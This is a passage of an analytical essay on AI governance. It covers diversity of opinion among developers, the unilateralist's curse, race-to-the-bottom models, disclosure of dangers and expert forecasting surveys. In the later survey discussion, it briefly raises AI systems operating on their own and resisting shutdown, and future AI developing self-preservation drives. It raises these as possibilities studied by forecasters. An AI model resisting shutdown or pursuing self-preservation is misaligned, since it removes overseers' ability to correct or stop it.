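Zollman found the same danger in a 2010 version of his model. He gave some groups strong initial opinions, which a few results could not shift. This stubbornness protected them from early bad luck, and among these groups, the ones that shared all their results did best. Stubbornness and sparse connections each improved a group's chances on their own, but together they made things worse, and many groups with both had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

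Kitcher worked out when it is worth keeping two rival theories alive. Suppose one of them must be true, with probabilities q₁ for the favourite and q₂ for its rival. If everyone works on the favourite, the group gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false, so the expected gain is (q₁ − q₂) × u₁. If the group divides its effort, there is some probability p that the true theory overcomes its problems and settles the dispute. The group then gains u₂, which is less than u₁ because part of the work went into a false theory. Otherwise it gains nothing. Dividing is better when:

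p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If u₂ is three-quarters of u₁ and the favourite is 55% likely, the group should divide as long as the chance of settling the dispute is above about 13%. If the favourite is instead 90% likely, the group should not divide even if doing so is certain to settle the dispute. Dividing also gains nothing in this model if no experiment can decide between the two theories in the time available.

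An advocate of variety in AI could fairly object that Kitcher underestimates the harm of a shared mistake. If everyone backing the wrong theory would do ten times as much harm as everyone backing the right one would do good, the group should hesitate to unite even behind a theory that is 90% likely to be true. This is a strong version of the worry about errors that nobody can correct. But the calculation still counts no loss from leaving the dispute open. That is reasonable for chemists, since those who worked on phlogiston harmed nobody else, but not for AI developers, since one that holds the wrong theory could release a dangerous model because of it.

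### Whether varied groups beat the best individuals

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that scientific breakthroughs will come from varied teams of AI agents, not from one superintelligent agent. They rely partly on Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem. Under its conditions, a randomly picked group of problem solvers will outperform a group of the individually best solvers.

In Hong and Page's simulation, each solver improved a solution until it could find nothing better, then passed the solution to the next solver. The possible solutions lay around a ring, and each solver was a short list of step sizes for moving along it. The best solvers tended to have similar lists, so they got stuck in the same places, and a second solver often could not improve on the first one's solution.

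Suppose two experts can each solve the same eight of ten puzzles. A weaker solver can solve only five, but these include the two that the experts can't. The two experts together solve eight puzzles, while one expert and the weaker solver together solve all ten. If the weaker solver's five puzzles were all among the experts' eight, she would add nothing, however unusual her methods.

The theorem requires that for every imperfect solution, someone in the pool can improve on it, and that the solvers agree on which solutions are better. These conditions are hard to meet in AI policy, where one person may see a slower release as an improvement and another may see it as a loss.

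In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from its assumptions. The proof lets the pool of solvers grow until the group of the best consists of copies of a single solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. A large enough random group is practically certain to include someone who can get past any given obstacle. That the random group beats these identical solvers does not show that varied amateurs would beat a team of experts who differ from one another.

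Thompson's objection is persuasive, so nobody should cite the theorem as proof that diversity matters more than ability. The puzzle example still holds, because a second expert who always fails where the first one fails adds little. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, used another model and found that varied ways of searching help only when the problem is hard enough. A government choosing people to test a frontier model should therefore want competent evaluators who look for different faults, and it has no reason to add somebody merely because they disagree with the rest.

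### What averaging can and cannot do

Groups often combine forecasts by averaging them, and here the value of variety follows from simple algebra. For any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. The identity follows from splitting each forecaster's error into two parts, the forecast minus the mean and the mean minus the truth. When the sum of these parts is squared and averaged over the group, the cross terms cancel because the forecasts' differences from the mean add up to zero. This leaves the spread plus the squared error of the mean.

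Suppose three developers forecast how many times faster AI research will go once AI systems do most of it. They say 2, 10 and 30, and the truth turns out to be 10. Their average is 14, so its squared error is 16. The individual squared errors are 64, 0 and 400, which average 154.7. The spread, which is the average squared distance of the forecasts from 14, is 138.7. Subtracting the spread from the average individual error gives the squared error of the average, 154.7 − 138.7 = 16. The average is much better than a typical forecast because the low guess partly offsets the high one.

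This doesn't imply that a group should try to increase its spread. If the forecast of 30 were 90 instead, the spread would rise from 138.7 to 1,578.7, but the average forecast would become 34 and its squared error would rise from 16 to 576. The error would rise because the worse forecast adds more to the average squared error of the individual forecasts than it adds to the spread.

Three developers who all said 12 would have no spread, and their squared error would be only 4. So the identity guarantees that the average forecast does at least as well as the forecasters do on average, but not that a varied group beats a uniform one or that the average beats the best forecaster. In the original example, the developer who said 10 was exactly right and averaging made the answer worse, though nobody knew beforehand whom to trust.

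Someone also has to collect the forecasts, average them and act on the result. A regulator could do this when deciding how long safety tests should take. Three companies that each plan by their own forecast get no benefit from the average.

### Disagreement inside the making of one AI system

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, study disagreement among people who work on a single AI system by labelling data, searching for faults and helping to write rules for its behaviour. Developers commonly have these people work alone and then settle differences by majority vote or averaging. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that this can throw away the most useful answers.

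Their main example is software that detects hate speech. If most of the people labelling posts don't recognize a particular slur, a majority vote discards the labels of those who do. They cite earlier research in which such systems missed homophobic posts and too often marked harmless posts in African American English as toxic. Adding people from the affected group may not solve the problem, because belonging to a group does not by itself make someone an expert on abuse directed at it.

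Disagreement can be just as useful when a question has a factual answer. One evaluator may notice that an attacker could combine a model's output with another dataset to identify a private person. If her colleagues don't know the dataset exists, a developer who goes by majority vote will treat her warning as an error. If the developer instead asks all the evaluators for their reasons, her colleagues can check whether she is right.

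Fazelpour and Fleisher describe several ways in which disagreement improves a group's judgement. People who expect a challenge prepare better and bring more evidence. Each side looks hard for flaws in the other's case, so a bias that would mislead one person can help the group. When well-informed colleagues disagree, everyone has reason to be less confident. A developer that reports only the majority's verdict hides this uncertainty from whoever decides whether to release the model.

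They don't recommend preserving every minority opinion. Variety adds little to routine tasks, and people with different backgrounds may find it harder to work together. They also think an AI system should present views in proportion to their support where experts have good reason to agree, because giving each side equal space would make outlying views seem better supported than they are.

This is good advice for a developer, but it doesn't show that the industry needs companies with different philosophies. A single company could recruit a varied team and record its disagreements carefully, and companies with very different opinions could still silence their own dissenters. Fazelpour and Fleisher also distinguish suppressing dissent during one system's development from the problem of many systems being alike.

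### What AI developers would have to do

In the models where variety leads a group to the truth, people can see at least some of one another's evidence, but AI developers often can't. For example, until OpenAI disclosed the message board its agents had shared, no other company could learn from it. People who favor variety therefore have as much reason as anyone to want a common rule on reporting incidents.

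The group also needs a test that can end the dispute. Kitcher assumed that researchers would recognize a correct answer when they saw one. Some disagreements about AI can be settled this way, such as whether a model can break into real software. But there is no agreed test of whether people will be able to control a system much more capable than themselves. A method can appear to work on today's models and fail on later ones. A range of views may still be valuable on that question, but there is little reason to expect it to produce agreement in time.

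The case for temporary variety does not apply to disagreements about values, because no test will settle them. Lawmakers will have to decide those by vote or compromise.

Finally, people have to be willing to change their minds, as Amodei did about slowing down. Executives find this harder when their company's income depends on the old view, and harder still once they have defended it in public. Developers could make it easier by stating in advance which results would change their policy. Meta could say what kind of incident would persuade it that a coordinated slowdown was necessary, and Anthropic could say what evidence would persuade it that one was not. A company that cannot name any such result is unlikely to learn much from its rivals' experiments.

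## What happens when each developer can act on its own view

Averaging forecasts helps developers only if they act on the average. When each decides for itself whether to release a model, the one with the highest opinion of the release goes ahead regardless of the others' doubts.

### Five developers and one harmful release

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any member of a group can do something that affects everybody. The members all want what is best for everybody and judge honestly whether the act would help, but their judgements contain errors. A harmful act will happen if even one member overrates it enough, and this becomes more likely as the group grows. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner often pays too much because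 the highest bid tends to come from whoever most overestimated the item's value.

One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Now suppose that five developers could each release a similar model, and that releasing it would be harmful, with a value of −1 to the world. Each developer's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the model if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. This happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five avoid such an error is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one of them releases the model is 58%. With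 ten developers, it is 82%.

If the five voted and followed the majority, they would release the model only 3% of the time. Averaging their estimates would lower this error rate to 1.3%, because an average also reflects how strongly each developer holds its view.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. If all five developers relied on the same flawed test and made the same error, the chance of a harmful release would be 16% whether they voted or acted alone. Independent errors lower that chance to 3% when the majority decides, but raise it to 58% when each developer can act alone, because a single mistaken developer is then enough to cause the release. A range of views therefore makes harm less likely when developers decide together and more likely when they decide separately.

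In this example, profit doesn't influence any developer's decision. If the prospect of profit led each developer to release any model it rated above −0.5, the 58% would rise to 84%.

### How many developers should have to agree

Requiring everyone's consent leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose the release is good, with a value of +1, but all five developers have to approve it. Each approves 84% of the time, so at least one blocks the release 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and compare it to the veto of each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council.

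Rules between these two extremes make both mistakes less often than the worse extreme does:

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance of allowing a harmful release (−1) | Chance of blocking a beneficial release (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

If harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common, and allowing a harmful release is as bad as blocking a beneficial one, the best rule is to require approval from three of the five developers. But developers may leave harm to outsiders out of their estimates. If this made allowing a harmful release ten times as bad as blocking a beneficial one, it would be better to require four approvals. Requiring all five would still be too strict, because it would block many more beneficial releases while stopping hardly any more harmful ones.

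A regulator would face the same trade-off. If it knew no more than a single developer, it would allow 16% of harmful releases and block 16% of beneficial ones. Letting developers decide alone would allow 58% of harmful releases, but it would still be far better than the regulator if most releases are beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point with a deliberately silly rule that lets the tallest person decide. The rule removes the group's bias towards acting but doesn't reduce that person's own errors.

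A single developer can also spoil a voluntary slowdown. Suppose a joint pause would be worth +1, but only if all five developers take part. There is again a 58% chance that at least one misjudges the pause and refuses. When each developer decides everything for itself, harmful releases are too common and useful pauses too rare, even if everyone means well.

Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that counting only those able to act may skew the result, because people who thought a project harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out. This probably applies to AI. Some researchers who think frontier models are too dangerous to build have stayed out of the companies that build them, so a vote among those companies would not count these researchers' views. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the moral case for giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect.

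### Ways to reduce the curse

Developers could start by sharing their data and reasoning, since one of them may know of a danger the rest have missed. But people often still disagree after a thorough briefing. Sharing may also be unsafe if the information would help somebody build a weapon.

A developer could also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than their estimate, because winning would suggest that the estimate was too high. Similarly, a developer should ask what it would mean if it were the only one willing to release a model. If four competent rivals with similar models had held back, it would probably have overlooked something.

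Bostrom and colleagues worked out how cautious this should make people when good and bad projects are equally common. With four people able to act, each should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value to be above 1, rather than above 0. The higher threshold cuts the chance that somebody acts from about 50% to 9% if the true value is −1, and somebody still acts 94% of the time if it is +1.

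*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common belief that the unilateralist's curse affects any group whose members act separately, however rational they are. The correction is fair, but the remedy, a stricter standard for release, works only if all the developers apply it and know roughly how many others could release a similar model. A company that applies it alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

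The third remedy is to let somebody else decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Developers would accept the decision but stay free to criticize it, as Mill wanted. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when a large group in America agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They met at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 and broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

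National laws can also reduce the curse, but they may recreate it between countries. If each government decides separately what to allow, the most optimistic government is the most likely to permit a harmful release.

### Whether history favours people who act alone

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice might not have served people well in the past. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the other officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the documents secret. Many scientific advances also began with people whose contemporaries opposed them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, uses this concession against the paper.

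Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. They also suggest that people in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority, and that a tendency to act alone helped correct this. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so they may no longer need the correction.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often control the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing despite signs of side effects, because later testing exists to catch them. An economy likewise needs entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas are worthless.

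These examples depend on somebody catching the mistakes before they do much damage. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, areas with little regulation and new technologies, and he wrote in 2016 that future AI would combine all three. His argument seems a better guide to AI than history as a whole.

### Best-shot and weakest-link problems

Whether developers should act separately also depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished best-shot problems, in which everyone gets the benefit of the largest single effort, from weakest-link problems, in which everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest effort provides.

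Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of finding a method that makes advanced models safe. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But suppose everyone is safe only if all five avoid a catastrophic release, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that they all do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten developers, the chance of finding the method rises to 89%, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to 35%.

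Every developer's risk counts in the catastrophe example, whereas only the largest counts in Hirshleifer's weakest-link case. But the careless developer still matters most. If four developers each have a 99% chance of being safe and the fifth has a 50% chance, the chance that all five are safe is 48%. Making the first four perfectly safe would raise this only to 50%, while bringing the fifth up to 90% would raise it to 86%.

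Several of the problems that AI developers face fit one description or the other:

| Task | Kind of problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way to align advanced models | Best-shot | Every developer can use one published method |
| Discovering a flaw in widely used software | Best-shot | Defenders need only one report |
| Keeping dangerous model weights from thieves | Weakest-link | A thief needs only one copy |
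| Preventing a catastrophic release | Weakest-link | One release can harm everyone |

Solving a best-shot problem often leaves a weakest-link problem. If Anthropic published a reliable way to align models, the search would be over, but any developer that found the method expensive could ignore it. Similarly, a repair for a software flaw protects only the hospitals that install it. The portfolio argument therefore supports variety in the search for a method, but once someone finds one that works, safety depends on everyone using it.

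Developers can contribute too little money and effort in both cases, for different reasons. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would rely most on others' efforts in best-shot problems and least in weakest-link ones, and their experiments confirmed this. If one solution will serve everyone, each developer is tempted to wait for a rival to pay for it, which is a reason for public funding. If everyone's safety depends on the smallest effort, each developer that cares about the danger has a reason to match the others. Disagreement among developers does the most harm in this case, because a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary has no such reason.

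### How racing changes the choice

So far each developer's level of care has been a given. In practice, a company may take less care because it has rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this effect as a race to build the first very powerful AI. The model works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
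2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. Every team values a disaster at 0. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others.

The number e measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

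Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is d × s × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway with a chance of 1/n, and in that case it has added d to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is d/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives:

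s = μ / (e × n)

If this value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Under the formula, extra teams are dangerous because a team with more rivals is less likely to win with a safe AI, so it has less to lose by cutting corners on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 4 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is:

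| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the precautions the leader takes depend on its lead over the second team. If the second team is close behind, the leader has to drop almost all its precautions to stay ahead.

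Adding teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Halving enmity (e) to 0.5 reduces the three risks for five teams from 20% to 0%, from 33% to 4%, and from 45% to 27%. Disagreements about values can increase enmity, because a developer that expects a rival to use AI for bad ends will mind losing more than one that only doubts the rival's research methods. Developers with very different values could check one another's power, as Zuckerberg hopes, but they would also have more reason to race.

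### Which assumptions carry the result

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed the first assumption for a race between two countries, so that a country slightly ahead is only somewhat more likely to win. They found that when the countries learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but drastically cut safety if they are close. Making capabilities public increases the danger overall only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

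Ignorance can also drive a race, as it did with the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

The effect of having more competitors is also uncertain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, and above a certain number the firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds the opposite in a model where everyone dies if the competitors' unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everybody less reckless.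 But the most reckless competitor still determines how much risk the others can end up taking.

These models give a reason to reduce what a company gains by cutting safety, since none of these races would be dangerous without that gain. They do not support a firm rule about how many frontier developers there should be.

### When rivals slow down by themselves

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

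In the simplest case this risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Write α for how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β for how fast it falls with its rival's, and g for the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Two rates of disaster then divide the possible outcomes:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms never agree to pace themselves for good.
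- Between that rate and (1 − g)α, they may either race or pace.
- Above (1 − g)α, it no longer makes sense for both always to race.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the dividing rates are 0.5 and 1 disasters per unit of time. Between these rates, both firms would be better off pacing, but each needs assurance that the other will too.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the two firms agree on how likely a disaster is. If one firm believed the disaster rate was below 0.5, it would expect to gain by racing no matter what its rival did. Voluntary pacing is therefore more fragile when developers disagree about the danger, even if most would prefer to slow down.

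Secrecy makes pacing harder too, because a firm that can hide its new AI models can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but teams in their model choose only once, so they learn only how close the race is. Firms that can respond to each other also learn whether anybody is cheating. An embedded evaluator might confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed limit while revealing little about how close its rivals are.

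Fear of disaster may not be enough to stop a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that if a catastrophe would ruin both competitors, each faces the same loss from it whether it deploys or waits, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. Even a larger catastrophe would then deter neither competitor. This holds only if waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, and Tan also assumes that the winner takes almost everything. Yet *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes conditions in which two countries with nearly equal capabilities would both find it rational to pause. The main disagreement is over whether one party's restraint reduces the danger or just changes who causes it.

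People in experiments seem to focus more on their rivals than on the risk. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate payoff but increased the player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

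Contrary to what the researchers had predicted, people chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it. The last two findings came from exploratory analysis, and in this experiment the risk fell only on the player, not on everybody. Even so, the results give some reason to doubt that cautious leaders would be enough to keep a company cautious.

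### When one developer discloses a danger

A rule against acting alone could stop the one developer that has found a serious danger from warning others. If all five had to approve a warning, any of them could block it to protect its sales. Warning people is a best-shot task, meaning that one success is enough, so common rules should generally let any developer, or any employee, do it without asking the rest. A single person can raise a false alarm, but others can usually check the evidence before they act on it, whereas they have no such chance once a dangerous model's weights are public.

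Some disclosures are dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the details might help people develop defences or make a weapon, and one scientist who favours publication can decide for all of them. A rule on disclosure would have to distinguish between saying that a danger exists and explaining how to reproduce it.

Even a warning without such details can speed up a race. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model able to find such vulnerabilities. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

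In Ding's model, a laboratory with proof of a danger decides whether to publish a warning. If it does, defenders act to make an accident less likely, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own work. The laboratories that have made the most progress lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. Voluntary warnings may therefore be least common from the laboratories whose warnings would reveal the most.

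Warnings still make everyone safer on balance if the laboratory's only reward for publishing one is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too. It would publish only if the benefit to defenders outweighed the extra danger from a faster rival. But if it also earns a subsidy or good publicity, it may warn even when the rival's response does more harm than the warning prevents. Ding finds that a subsidy should therefore be limited, and in some cases zero.

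Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce how often a public warning leads a rival to speed up. Such a channel would suit a software flaw that a few companies can repair quietly. It would help less with a danger that ends only when every developer stops, because the developer that reports the danger has no power over the others.

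## How far apart and how independent the views and methods really are

A vote among developers can prevent most harmful releases if their errors are independent, but it prevents none if they all make the same error. How independent their errors are depends on how far experts and developers disagree, and on whether the developers' models and safety methods tend to fail together.

### What experts expect

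The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys. The 339 experts included highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy specialists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions.

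The experts disagreed widely on many questions. A quarter of them thought AI had more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance below 30%. The top quarter of forecasts had drugs discovered with AI bringing in most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter had them bringing in less than 10% of it.

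Individual experts were also unsure of their own forecasts. Murphy and colleagues calculated that differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. A government that knew which expert to trust would still face about half of the uncertainty.

Profession explained very little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, but members of each group disagreed with one another. A committee with one member from each group could easily end up with four people who expect much the same thing, so whoever appoints it should ask the candidates for their forecasts first.

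The leaders of the frontier labs predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rejected such early dates. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming the panel did agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier.

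The definitions differ, so the exact number of years between 2029 and 2050 doesn't mean much. But executives who disagree sharply about regulation have similar views about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and those views are at one end of the range among experts. A policy that preserved only the developers' opinions would lose most of the disagreement about timing.

### How much depends on the wording

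Surveys about catastrophe can look wildly inconsistent because they ask about different things. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panel members gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

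| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

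Another survey from 2026 sounds far more alarming, but it set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. According to *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, catastrophes included events causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, whereas the institute's question required more than 800 million deaths.

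The wording may not explain the whole difference. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The institute's panel gave a 62% chance to a disaster that could be much smaller, over 24 years. But if one chain of events would set off all 18 catastrophes together, the combined chance would be 10%. So the two surveys' results may differ a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the experts thought the risks were connected.

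Older surveys have the same problem. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked thousands of researchers who had published at AI conferences about the future of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of them gave more than a 10% chance to catastrophic outcomes. Some of that 40% could have been thinking of ruined elections and others of human extinction.

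### Whether debate narrows the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a study in April and May 2023 and published the results the following year. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 worried participants were all experts in the field, and most of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. Participants read, argued online and talked by video for eight weeks. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

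The forecasts barely moved. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them gave a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments. They were encouraged that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause of their disagreement. The two sides started from different pictures of the world. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The two sides' forecasts were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the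 next thousand years. The skeptics gave this a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

Field suspects that ignorance plays a larger part. His survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that engineers could switch off if it misbehaved. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own, including self-preservation. The first group knew less about the ideas behind AI safety. Overall, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had only heard the name. This is the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals.

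But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field asked participants to read one of three short warnings about technology or a short news article that didn't mention extinction, and none of the four clearly changed their opinions. The institute's skeptics had spent about two working weeks on the subject without being persuaded.

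One result from Field's survey suggests that the camps are less separate than their public quarrels imply. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. But the sample is small, and only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, so those already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer.

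Events seem to have moved people more than arguments did. In the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, the institute's panel rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology like electricity and 9 means one like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, although nobody had asked the two groups to debate. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between the public and the experts widened.

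### Disagreements that events can settle

Some of the panel's disagreements have already been tested. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the community around the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof. Forecasters who gave AI less than a 30% chance of such a result by 2040 were too pessimistic. Someone who had equally trusted two forecasters, one who put the chance at 81% and one who put it at 30%, should now favour the first by 73% to 27%, because 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.30) = 0.73.

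This is useful evidence about who understands the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence about who understands its dangers. In the 2023 project, the 22 participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about catastrophe by 2100. One of the best they found was evaluators discovering that AI systems could operate on their own and resist being shut down. On average over the possible results, they expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

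The institute's 2026 forecasts make near-term events look more important. The median expert's estimate of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Two experts who reason about danger the same way could therefore give very different forecasts because one expects AI to advance faster, and by 2030 they would know who was right about the pace. But a fivefold increase would raise the 2023 skeptics' estimate from 0.12% to only 0.6%, still far below the worried group's 20%. That gap will probably not close in time to help lawmakers.

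The gap between estimates of AI risk may not have to close before people can agree on policy. One of the 2023 skeptics thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. People with different estimates can agree on what to do if both estimates are above the level at which they would act.

People with widely different views about the distant future can also make the same mistake about the near future. METR measures the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public what that length would be for the best model by the end of the year. Their median answers were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes,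 with more than seven months of the year left, so all three medians were probably too low.

### How many independent opinions five developers have

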